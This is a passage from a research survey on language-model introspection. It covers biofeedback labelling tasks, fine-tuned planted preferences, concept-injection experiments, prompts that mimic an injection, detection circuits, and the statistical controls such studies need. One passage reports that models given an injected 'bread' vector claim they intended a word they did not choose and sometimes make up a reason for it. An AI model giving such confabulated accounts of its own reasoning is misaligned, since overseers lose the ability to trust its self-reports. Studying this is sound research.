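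The goal and the scores are in the prompt, so the question is how the model used them. It could work out which way to move an unexplained score by comparing the scores with its activations on earlier turns, which its attention heads can read. That would count as using access to its own states.

The model could also be reacting in a general way to success or failure. Twelve of the 42 measurements describe how the activations change from token to token, so one broad change in processing could move many of them together. The confidence intervals don't rule this out, because the researchers calculated them by resampling the 40 sentences while keeping the same 42 measurements. The intervals therefore indicate whether the effect would recur with other sentences, but not with other measurements. Baldelli and colleagues also acknowledge that random scores might affect a model differently when it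 is aiming high than when it is aiming low.

Researchers could help tell these explanations apart by taking the scores from direction A in one session and direction B in another, while keeping the sentence, the goal and the prompt wording the same. If the model uses the scores to find the right direction, its activations should shift more along A when the scores come from A than when they come from B. A general reaction to doing well would not produce this difference.

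Even precise control wouldn't show that a model knows what it is doing. Baldelli and colleagues didn't ask their models to report what had changed, and they don't claim that the effect is introspection. A model might learn to shift an activation without being able to report the shift, and it might also be able to report activations that it can't change.

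## Can planted preferences or altered activations rule out learning from the input?

In the reporting and control tasks, the prompt contains labels or scores that a model can learn from. Two other designs keep the answer out of the prompt. In one, researchers fine-tune a model to have randomly chosen preferences, then ask it what they are. In the other, they alter a model's activations while it reads a fixed text and ask whether it notices anything.

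### Preferences that no prompt describes

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, made up shopping habits for 100 agents, each with a different kind of decision. Macbeth chose between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The two options always differed in the same five attributes, such as ceiling height and floor area. The researchers gave each attribute a random weight w between −100 and 100, and the agent always chose the option with the higher total

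score = w₁o₁ + w₂o₂ + w₃o₃ + w₄o₄ + w₅o₅

where each o is an attribute's value on a standard scale. Suppose only two attributes mattered, with a weight of 80 for ceiling height and −40 for natural light. A condo with values of 0.9 and 0.5 would score 72 − 20 = 52, and one with values of 0.5 and 0 would score 40, so Macbeth would choose the first.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each agent. The training examples never stated the weights the agent gave to each attribute. The models then made new choices for each agent, and the researchers used logistic regression to estimate the weights from those choices. These estimates correlated with the planted weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the models had largely learned the preferences. In separate conversations, the researchers asked each model to imagine choosing as the agent and to report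 how heavily it weighed each attribute, without stating its choice.

The table shows how closely the reported weights correlated with the weights behind the choices.

| Model giving the report | Agents | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any fine-tuning | Original 100 | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on choices | Original 100 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training in self-report | Original 100 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
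| After training on choices | 100 new agents | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| After further training in self-report | 100 new agents | 0.71 | 0.70 |

In-context learning can't explain the result in the second row, because the prompt contained no examples of the agent's choices. Common sense can't explain it either, because an agent was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones, and the untrained models' guesses were close to useless. But a correlation of 0.5 is moderate, and means that the reports account for about a quarter of the variation in the weights.

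To train self-report, the researchers showed the models the correct weights for 50 agents and tested them on the other 50, then swapped the two groups. The models couldn't have learned the tested weights from these examples, but they may have learned how to use the scale. A model asked how heavily it weighs price from −100 to 100 might answer 80 because price matters a lot, when the right answer is −80 because it prefers low prices. Examples would correct this misunderstanding without improving the model's knowledge of its preferences.

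The results for the new agents are weaker evidence of self-knowledge. The models had not been trained on those agents' choices, so they relied on their own ideas about things such as which cereal Jean Valjean would like. Another model with similar ideas might guess the weights just as well. The experiment did not test this, because it compared each model only with itself before the self-report training.

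### Stored facts and causal bypassing

The prompt doesn't contain the planted weights, but the training data determines them. Anyone with Macbeth's 50 choices could estimate his weights by regression, and someone who read about those choices in a novel could say that he liked high ceilings. The models may have learned the same sort of fact about Macbeth during fine-tuning, while learning to choose as he would. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and take no position on whether their models introspected.

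In a forum post, Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, gave the general problem a name. To test whether a report depends on an internal state, an experimenter changes the state and checks whether the report changes. The experimenter hopes for the first of these causal structures but may get the second:

- training → preference → report
- training → preference, and separately training → report

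In the second case, the report is accurate but doesn't depend on the preference, so it isn't what Atkinson and colleagues call grounded. Morris and Plunkett think the distinction matters for safety because training can't store a fact for every situation a model will meet, while a report that depends on the state itself could stay accurate in new situations.

More fine-tuning wouldn't settle the question, because if researchers retrained a model to choose low ceilings for Macbeth and its report changed too, the new training might have replaced the stored fact. To settle it, they would have to examine how the model produces its choices and its reports.

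### Do choices and reports use the same computation?

Atkinson and colleagues repeated the preference training on Qwen3 models by adding a small set of trainable weights, called an adapter, to each model. Models of every size learned to choose well, but only the largest, with 32 billion weights, began to report the planted preferences accurately.

Accurate reports also came late in training. After 1,000 steps, the choices of a version of the 32B model correlated at 0.82 with the planted weights, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. After 3,000 steps, still without any training in self-report, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. A model can evidently learn to act on a preference well before it can describe that preference.

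When Atkinson and colleagues removed the adapter layer by layer, they found that the preferences had moved five or six layers earlier between the two checkpoints. They suggest that the model's existing machinery for putting information into words can use only preferences that are available early enough. An experiment with the 14B model supports this. Training all 40 layers had produced poor reports, but training only the first 10, 15 or 20 produced much better ones.

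They then tested whether choices and reports relied on the same parts of the model. Starting from each checkpoint, they trained a further adapter for each of 32 new characters and estimated how much each part of the adapter contributed to choosing and to reporting. The two sets of contributions had an average similarity of 0.34 in the models with accurate reports and 0.08 in the others, on a scale where 1 means an identical pattern. In a more direct test, they switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and measured performance on the other. Recovering a given share of the adapter's effect took 8 to 12 times fewer parts in the models with accurate reports than in the others.

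These results make it less likely that the accurate models used separate records for choosing and reporting. But every accurate model started from the later checkpoint and every inaccurate one from the earlier checkpoint, so other effects of the extra training might have contributed to the difference. The two groups' similarity scores also overlap, so the method can't reliably classify a single model. Atkinson and colleagues note that an accurate model with a low score might be reporting correctly through an unrelated mechanism.

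A shared computation doesn't require a model to monitor its own decisions either. If the model stores Macbeth's preferences in one place and uses them both to choose and to report, its reports are based on what drives its choices, but it need not represent itself as choosing. This would be enough for many practical purposes, but it is not the second-order computation that Singh and colleagues require.

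### Adding a concept to the activations

Concept injection changes a model's state without any training. The best-known experiments are by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. To make a vector for "bread", he recorded a model's activations after the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for the same request about other words. He then told the model that he could inject thoughts into its mind and would do so on some trials. On those trials, he added the vector to its activations at one layer, from just before the question through its answer. The model had to say whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about.

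Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of injected trials at the best layer and strength. To count as a success, it had to report an injection before mentioning the concept, and then name the concept correctly. Without an injection, Anthropic's released models made no false reports in 100 trials, which is statistically compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. These were the strongest models Lindsey tested, and Anthropic has since released much more capable ones.

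A pattern in the prompt can't produce this result. Suppose an observer who sees only the prompt answers "yes" with probability p. The prompt is the same on both kinds of trial, so the observer's expected hit rate and false-alarm rate are both p, and

hit rate − false-alarm rate = p − p = 0

For Opus 4.1, the difference was about 20 percentage points. Requiring the model to report the injection first also rules out the explanation that it inferred something was wrong from its own text about bread.

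In another experiment, Lindsey asked a model for the word that came to mind when it read a sentence, but filled in its reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". Asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. If he had added a vector representing "bread" to its activations before the reply, the model more often said it had intended the word and sometimes made up a reason. Adding the vector after the reply didn't have a similar effect. The model apparently uses its earlier activations to judge whether it intended a word, though here the added vector made its answer false.

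The ability is fragile. When Lindsey asked "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without explaining the experiment, injections raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 responses suggested that the model had noticed the injection. Random vectors had to be much larger than concept vectors to have any effect, and the model then reported only 9 of 100.

### A prompt that mimics an injection

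Singh and colleagues accept that success in this test shows privileged access, because nobody could get the answers from the text alone. But they doubt that a model recognises that its own activations have changed. It may only notice that something is odd, and report an injection because the prompt led it to expect one.

To test this, they added a third condition, which they call gaslighting. They added sentences to the prompt that pushed a concept, such as "You are obsessed with apples," and left the activations unchanged. A model that recognises tampering with its activations should report an injection when the apple vector is added, but not when the prompt repeatedly mentions apples.

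When they could answer only "injection" or "no injection", Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-3-27B detected some real injections and made few false reports on ordinary trials, much as Claude had. But they also reported injections in the gaslight condition, which would be expected if they were only detecting that something was odd.

This version of the test isn't quite fair, because a model that noticed the strange sentences had no way to say so. A revised version therefore added "prompt manipulation" as a third answer. Llama-3.1-70B performed close to chance on it and chose "injection" too often. Gemma mostly answered that nothing had happened. Qwen2.5-72B, which had almost never reported an injection in the first version, chose either kind of manipulation in at most 7.7% of cases and didn't distinguish between the two. With different wording, Llama attributed real injections to the prompt about as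 often as to its activations.

The choice of layer may have made the two conditions harder to tell apart. Singh and colleagues searched for the injection layer and strength that gave the most correct answers, and for Llama-3.1-70B the best layer was 2 of 80. A concept added that early goes through almost all the processing that a word in the prompt would. Opus 4.1 did best with injections about two thirds of the way through its layers, which might be easier for a model to distinguish from text.

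One reply is that a model can confuse two sources of an internal state and still have access to that state, just as a man can feel his heart racing without knowing whether coffee or fear is the cause. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, similarly treat anomaly detection as compatible with introspection. They count noticing an internal change as introspective access if the report depends on the change, doesn't come from reading the model's own output, and isn't a direct translation of the change into words. Singh and colleagues concede that some prompts will probably always produce activations similar to those under injection, so it may be impossible to separate the two in general.

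The reply is right about access, because gaslight trials can't explain why a model answers differently on two trials with the same text. But they show that a user who read "I detect an injected thought" from one of these models couldn't conclude that somebody had tampered with the model, because an insistent prompt might have caused the same response.

### Noticing that something is wrong, but not what

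Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, separated detecting an injection from identifying the concept. They ran far larger tests than Lindsey's, with 821 concepts and two of the biggest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B.

| Model | Detected the injection, by layer | Named the right concept, by layer | False reports without injection |
|---|---|---|---|
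| Qwen3-235B | 3.6% to 53.9% | 1.3% to 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3% to 31.7% | 0.7% to 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

When Qwen detected an injection but named a wrong concept, the concept was "apple" 74.8% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21.3%. If the models had partial access to the concept, their errors should have been related to it, so that an injection of "ocean" might produce "river". Instead, they tended to name common, concrete and pleasant things. Even when asked simply to "Name a word", Qwen gives "apple" a probability of 97%.

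Other experiments also separated detection from identification. The researchers filled in the model's first reply with the concept itself, such as "Bread." instead of "Ok." This raised Qwen's identification rate by up to 17.7 points and its detection rate by up to 11.4, and caused no false reports on trials without an injection. When they stopped the injection before the model began its answer, it detected about as many injections but mentioned the concept much less often, at least for later layers. Correct names for the concept also came later in the answer than wrong ones. The models seem to detect first that something is unusual, and then either guess or eventually produce the right word as the injection keeps making it more likely.

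By contrast, *Latent Introspection* found that information about which concept researchers had injected remained in the model after the injection stopped. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the information may persist without the model recognising it as an injected thought. For example, injecting a vector for bread makes the word "bread" more likely whether or not the model detects the injection.

Their controls also showed that the headline detection rates overstate any introspection by Qwen. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. Even at a layer where it distinguished itself from the other model, a strong injection led it to claim 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It also agreed in 16.3% of coherent answers that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Some of its "yes" answers are therefore a side effect of disturbing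 the model while it answers a strange question. At the better layers, it detected its own injections more often than it agreed to any of these absurd claims, and only the difference might reflect introspection.

Lindsey had found no such bias on unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no", and Lederman and Mahowald's models also showed little of it on ordinary questions. The bias appeared when the questions resembled the injection prompt, so a control with ordinary questions can miss it.

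### Saying yes in order to mention bread

Causal bypassing could also affect injection experiments. Adding the bread vector may make a model say it is thinking about bread just by making it say "bread". Morris and Plunkett therefore put little weight on whether a model correctly identifies the injected concept. They originally thought the objection did not apply to detecting an injection, because the concept of bread is unrelated to the concept of being injected.

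A commenter on the post disagreed and gave the example of a playwright who bets that he can work "aardvark" into a play about brain stimulation. He has a scientist ask a patient whether she feels anything, and the patient says yes, she sees an aardvark. He wrote the "yes" because it let him use the word. An injection might similarly make a model more likely to mention bread, and claiming to detect a thought about bread is an easy way to do that. Morris and Plunkett added a note to the post accepting that detection might not avoid the problem.

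Lindsey tested this by telling the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, so that it could mention bread either way. Opus 4.1 still detected 18% of injections in 50 trials. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, offered two open models a reward for detection but a penalty for naming any concept. The models still detected injections at moderate rates, without false reports. The apples are also evidence against the playwright explanation, because a model that said "yes" in order to talk about bread would be expected to name bread rather than apples.

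### What happens inside a model that notices

A simpler form of bypassing would be for concept vectors to overlap with a direction that makes the model say "yes". Macar and colleagues tested this in Gemma-3-27B. If one direction d controlled the answer, an injected vector v would affect it through the projection v · d. Reversing the vector gives

(−v) · d = −(v · d)

so if v pushed the model towards "yes", −v would push it towards "no". At most one of them could trigger detection. The researchers took pairs of concepts that Gemma usually detected and injected the difference between them, first one way round and then the other. In 23.3% of the pairs, both versions triggered detection, so a single direction can't be the whole explanation. It does explain part of the effect. When they changed only the concepts' projections onto the direction that best separated detected from undetected ones,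 the detection rate for the usually detected concepts fell from 66.1% to 39.0%.

They traced detection to a two-stage circuit. Some features in the layers soon after the injection respond to disturbances in many directions, and they suppress a second group of features that otherwise make the model answer "no". Different mechanisms, mostly in later layers, identify the concept, which fits Lederman and Mahowald's finding that a model can do one without the other.

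The circuit depends on how developers train a model after it has learned to predict text. Before that training, Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. In OLMo-3.1-32B, which has published versions from each stage of training, the ability to tell whether there was an injection appeared at the stage that compares preferred answers with rejected ones. The training data didn't need to cover any particular subject. When the researchers shuffled which answer counted as preferred, the ability disappeared.

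The same training also seems to teach models to deny what they detect. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations that makes it refuse requests, its detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false reports rose from 0% to 7.3%. Adding one learned vector raised detection by 75 percentage points for concepts not used to train the vector, with no increase in false reports. In Lederman and Mahowald's experiments, when models answered "no" to a real injection, their middle layers often favoured "yes" 10 to 1,000 times more strongly than on trials without an injection, but later layers suppressed it. A success rate of 20% may therefore reflect a bias against answering "yes" as much as a lack of information.

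Singh and colleagues think this mechanism is compatible with their account. A circuit that responds to unusual activations and switches off a default "no" might be monitoring the model's states or just detecting things that don't fit the context.

### Which position did the researchers alter?

Zou and colleagues use a task in which a general tendency to say "yes" doesn't help. The prompt lists ten labelled words. The researchers add a concept vector to the activation at one of them, or at none, and the model has to give the label of the altered position or answer "none". They score only the first token of the answer, so the model can't draw on anything it has written. The text is the same wherever they add the vector, so an observer who saw only the text and always named a position would be right 10% of the time on average.

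| Model | Correct position, labels in order | Correct position, labels shuffled | Correct "none" without injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 58.6% | 50.4% | 89.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.6% | 31.0% | 62.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 78.9% | 53.0% | 87.8% |

All three models did far better than 10%, although they are small. The figures are averages over digit, letter and word labels, and results were poor for some combinations. With shuffled digits, Llama named a position in 87% of the trials where nothing had happened. The researchers chose the layer and strength that worked best and kept the 300 concepts that models located most accurately in preliminary tests, so performance on arbitrary concepts would probably be lower.

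Two controls narrow down what the models detect. When the researchers put the concept's own word in the list instead of injecting its vector, the models seldom picked out its position, so they were evidently not just looking for that word. When the researchers injected random vectors of the same size, accuracy fell below 10%. A mechanism that merely detects unusually large activations would have caught those too. But this result also counts against a general sense that "my processing is abnormal", which ought to respond to many kinds of abnormality. The models seem to be sensitive to a meaningful concept in the wrong place.

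Zou and colleagues traced the answers to two small groups of attention heads. In the middle layers, 32 "gate" heads affect whether the model reports any position. In a later layer, one or two "router" heads help select the position by attending to the token just after the altered one. When they redirected the router heads' attention to another candidate, the models most often named that candidate, though the effect was weaker in Gemma. When they reset the gate heads to their values from a run without an injection, the models tended to answer "none", even if the router heads still carried the location.

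A model can therefore have the location in its activations without reporting it, which suggests that the report isn't a direct translation of the injected vector into words. But finding a misspelled word in a list takes the same two steps, deciding whether there is one and then locating it, and that isn't introspection. Researchers could give the same models such a list and see whether the same gate heads control the answer. If so, the heads are probably general detectors of things that don't fit. If the heads respond only to injections, it would be harder to explain them as part of ordinary reading.

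## What must a study include to tell self-knowledge from learned patterns?

### Why "above chance" is the wrong comparison

When Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, asked Llama-3.3-70B how strongly it represented the true answer to a question, it picked the right one of three classes 46% of the time. They tested it on at least 810 items. If it had been guessing, its accuracy would have varied around 1/3 with a standard error of

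√(1/3 × 2/3 / 810) = 0.0166

Its score was therefore (0.46 − 0.333) / 0.0166, or about 7.6 standard errors above chance. Guessing would almost never produce such a result, but neither account proposes that the model guessed. A model could beat chance either by monitoring its beliefs or by learning a pattern in the questions, and the linear probe that saw only two names from each question scored even higher, at 0.50.

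The figure of 7.6 is also too high, because it treats the 810 items as independent. All the items in a run share the same 30 examples, so an unrepresentative set can cause the same mistake on hundreds of items. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues ran the test with five random seeds, and Llama's accuracy for the false answer had a standard deviation of 0.05 between runs. Independent items would give at most about 0.018, so something common to a whole run, most likely the examples, must have affected many answers at once. (Singh and colleagues understood the examples to be the same in all five runs, which would make the spread harder to explain.)

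Each question also seems to appear in three wordings. If the model always got all three right or all three wrong, the 810 items would count as only 270 independent items, and its score would be 4.4 standard errors above chance.

Tests of language models often contain groups of related items. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives formulas for standard errors that account for this grouping. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, accounting for shared passages tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an estimate that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

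A better calculation compares the model with the baseline item by item. If D is the difference between their accuracies, and exactly one of them is right on a share q of n independent items, the standard error of D is

√((q − D²) / n)

Suppose a model scores 0.46 and a baseline scores 0.50 on the same 810 items, and exactly one of them is right on 40% of the items. The standard error of the difference is 0.022, and the 95% confidence interval for the model's advantage runs from −8.3 to +0.3 percentage points. The baseline may not really be more accurate than the model, but the 95% interval excludes any advantage for the model above 0.3 points.

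### What makes a baseline fair

The baseline should have the same labeled examples as the model, or at least the same number. Both should be tested on the same items, with each class equally common. All wordings of a question should be either in the examples or in the test items, not in both. The belief-dominance probes did not meet the first condition, since they had 450 examples and the models had 30.

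The baseline should also be at least as capable as the model. A classifier that uses only words is a useful first check. If the model beats it, the next comparison should be with another language model of similar size, given the same prompt. This comparison stays within Song and colleagues' limit on how much computation the outsider may use.

Researchers can also bias a comparison by trying more versions of one method than of the other and reporting the best score for each. In Kazei's comparison of probes with prompt features, the most generous baseline even included the question's intended difficulty. But the probe's score was the best of 29 layers, while the baseline's was the best of only four versions. Kazei warns that the probe would therefore score slightly higher even if the activations added nothing, and that margins within a couple of points of zero are unreliable. Choosing the layer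 on separate data would remove this bias.

The outsider needs the text even when a study seems to be about activations alone. Some researchers train models to describe activations in words. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), points out that such a model may reconstruct the original text from the activations and base its description on that text. Recent studies have found this to be a common and serious problem.

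### Control tasks and selectivity

Research on probes faced a similar problem. A powerful probe can score well by learning a task for itself, even if the activations don't represent the property it predicts. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes to identify each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then trained the same kinds of probe on a control task, in which every word in the vocabulary had a random tag. "Dog" might always count as a preposition, for instance. A probe can learn such tags only by memorising them word by word. A probe's selectivity is

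selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, so its selectivity (the difference between the two) was 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Its high accuracy on the real task is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo, since the network could learn random tags almost as well. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer was 0.6 points more accurate than its second but 5.4 points less selective.

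Later researchers have designed control tasks to test for particular shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning into another run will work. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. This keeps position as useful as before, so a probe that does better on the real labels must be using something else. All 50 of the main probes did better on the real labels. In a biofeedback task, researchers could similarly shuffle labels among sentences of the same length and topic to test whether the model uses anything more than those two cues.

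Selectivity is harder to interpret when the learner is a language model. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that a prompted model scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech tags, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. By this measure, prompting looked like the least selective method in the study, although another test had indicated the opposite. Language models are good at learning new tasks, which may explain the high score on random tags.

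The same difficulty arises in biofeedback, because the model under study has to learn the task. A more useful control would keep the labels learnable and change only which model's activations they are computed from. If Llama learns labels computed from Qwen's activations as easily as labels computed from its own, its score probably reflects general learning ability.

### Why a null result needs a positive control

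A low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model lacks an ability. There may be too few examples to identify the direction, or the model may not understand the prompt. To rule out these explanations, researchers need to give the same test to a positive control, something known to have the ability. If the control also fails, the test was unsuitable.

Singh and colleagues partly addressed the shortage of examples by repeating the random relabelling experiment with a version of Qwen2.5-7B that accepts very long prompts. They gave it at least as many examples as its activations have entries. It again did well on the moral labels and badly on the arbitrary ones. Under the assumptions of the earlier calculation, an observer with perfect access to the activations would score about 71% with that many examples. Qwen's failure on the arbitrary labels is therefore more informative than those of the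 Llama models, which had at most 499 examples. But Qwen may be bad at using thousands of examples at once, and the experiment had no positive control to test that.

A biofeedback study needs two positive controls. The first is a classifier trained on the activations with the same examples the model gets, which shows whether those examples are enough to learn the task. The second is a copy of the model trained to read its own activations, which shows whether a language model can express the ability in this format. Training has produced a comparable ability in injection experiments, where Singh and colleagues cite a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B model that detected 95.5% of injections with no false alarms. A trained model's success doesn't show that models without this training have the ability, because the training may have created it.

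Researchers should also decide in advance how small an effect they will treat as no effect. A nonsignificant result may only mean that the study was too small. If they set the limit at 3 points, they can report a null result only when the whole confidence interval lies between −3 and +3.

### Which control answers which explanation

| Rival explanation | Control | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
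| The model favours the most common label | Equal classes in the examples and the test | Where any remaining accuracy comes from |
| The labels follow the meaning of the text | Random relabelling | Whether the new direction is too hard to learn |
| Individual words predict the labels | A classifier that sees only the words | Whether a better reader would match the model |
| Any capable model could learn the pattern | A second model with the same prompt | Whether each model just interprets texts in its own way |
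| Both models find the same questions hard | Questions that only one of them answers correctly | Whether this selection handicaps the outside predictor |
| The model raises its score by choosing good sentences | Other models as writers, or a fixed sentence | Whether it is reacting to good scores in general |
| The model repeats a stored description of itself | A change to its internal state without new training | Whether it represents that state as its own |
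| The model reports anything odd as an injection | A prompt that mimics an injection | Whether it noticed a change but mistook the source |
| The test can't detect the ability | A classifier on activations and a trained copy | Whether untrained models could have the ability |

### A complete biofeedback study

Suppose researchers want to know whether models use their own activations to predict biofeedback labels. They could combine the controls as follows.

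1. Choose two open models of similar ability from different families, A and B. Set aside 900 sentences for finding directions and 2,000 others for the test. Singh and colleagues had only 600 test sentences and used 500 in each run, so any two runs shared at least 400. Repeating the runs averages out the choice of examples but does little about the choice of sentences.

2. Find 40 directions in each model at a middle layer, so that later layers can read the activations. Draw the directions at random from the space of the first 50 principal components, after rescaling the components to equal variance. Keep a direction only if a classifier trained on the activations for 200 sentences can label new ones with at least 75% accuracy. The earlier formula predicts about 82% for 50 dimensions and 200 examples.

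3. For each direction, put 200 labeled sentences in the prompt and test 250 others, one at a time. Run everything twice, with the 0s and 1s swapped the second time. Give every prompt to both models, including those with labels from the other model's activations. Train a word-based classifier on the same examples.

4. Repeat the test with planted labels. Toss a coin for each sentence, both in the examples and in the test. While the model reads the sentence, add the direction to its activations for heads and subtract it for tails, shifting the projection by one standard deviation. Use the result of the toss as the label.

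5. Fine-tune a copy of each model on planted labels from other directions, then give it the test in step 4. This is the positive control.

In step 4, the label no longer depends on the text, so anyone who sees only the prompt will be right 50% of the time on average, however capable they are. If the projections normally follow a bell curve, an observer who could read them and knew the direction would be right about 84% of the time.

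The main result from step 3 is each model's advantage on its own labels:

advantage = ½ × [(A − B on A's labels) + (B − A on B's labels)]

Suppose A scores 72% and B 68% on A's labels, while B scores 70% and A 69% on B's labels. The advantage is (4 + 1) / 2 = 2.5 points. If A were better at learning from examples by a fixed amount, the first difference would rise and the second would fall by that amount, leaving the average unchanged.

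The study has 80 directions with 250 test sentences each, or 20,000 items. The items for one direction aren't independent, because they share the same examples. If the true advantage varies between directions with a standard deviation of 5 points, and exactly one model is right on 30% of items, the standard error is roughly

√(0.05² / 80 + 0.30 / 20,000) = 0.0068

The confidence interval then extends about 1.3 points either way, and the study has an 80% chance of detecting a true advantage of 1.9 points. If all 20,000 items used a single direction, the standard error would be 5 points, so adding directions helps far more than adding sentences. Because the directions share sentences, the final analysis should resample both directions and sentences.

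Before they start, the researchers should name the advantage and the accuracy on planted labels as their main results. Testing seven components at each of 32 layers would take 224 tests, and about 11 would be significant at the 5% level by chance. *evalci* (2026) describes software that corrects for this across every comparison, including those a researcher might prefer not to report.

The in-context learning explanation would gain strong support if both models beat chance in step 3, their advantage on their own labels was within 3 points of zero, and they scored within 3 points of 50% on the planted labels. The trained copies would also have to do well on the planted labels, say above 70%. If the trained copies failed too, the untrained models' failure would be very weak evidence.

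The case for self-access would need accuracy clearly above 50% on the planted labels. An advantage in step 3 would not be enough, because model A may misread a sentence the same way when the researchers compute the sentence's label and when the model predicts it.

Success on the planted labels would show that the model has privileged access, but not that it performs second-order computation. Adding a direction to the model's activations might make a sentence seem kinder or more formal to the model, which could then label the altered meaning as it would any other text. Using directions with no obvious meaning would make this explanation less likely but couldn't rule it out.

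Barez and colleagues recommend checking whether self-reports stay the same when the question is reworded. Here, the researchers could replace the instruction about the model's brain activation with a neutral request to predict the labels. If accuracy stayed the same, the request to introspect would have contributed nothing, although the model might be using its activations under both instructions.

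### What measures of human metacognition could add

The study above tests whether a model's labels are right. Researchers could also ask how confident the model is in each label and measure how well its confidence separates right labels from wrong ones. This measure tends to improve when the task is easier, so it can make a model that is good at the task look good at judging itself.

Psychologists use a quantity called meta-d′ to correct for this. It builds on d′, a measure of how well someone tells two kinds of item apart:

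d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. If a model calls 84% of true statements true and 16% of false ones true, d′ is about 1 − (−1) = 2. Meta-d′ is the d′ that would produce the observed relationship between confidence and accuracy if confidence made full use of the evidence behind the answer and nothing else. If meta-d′ is 1.2, the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is 0.6, which means that the model's confidence reflects only part of that evidence. A ratio above 1 would suggest that it also draws on something else.

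A high ratio doesn't establish introspection. Singh and colleagues point out that confidence can track accuracy through first-order evidence alone, without any representation of the model's own state. Meta-d′ corrects for how easy a task is overall, but not for differences in difficulty that any reader could notice, such as between the question about Paris and the one about the Lyon chess championship. Researchers could ask a second model how likely each of the first model's answers is to be right, and calculate meta-d′ from those ratings too. If the two values are similar, the first model's confidence needn't involve any private information.
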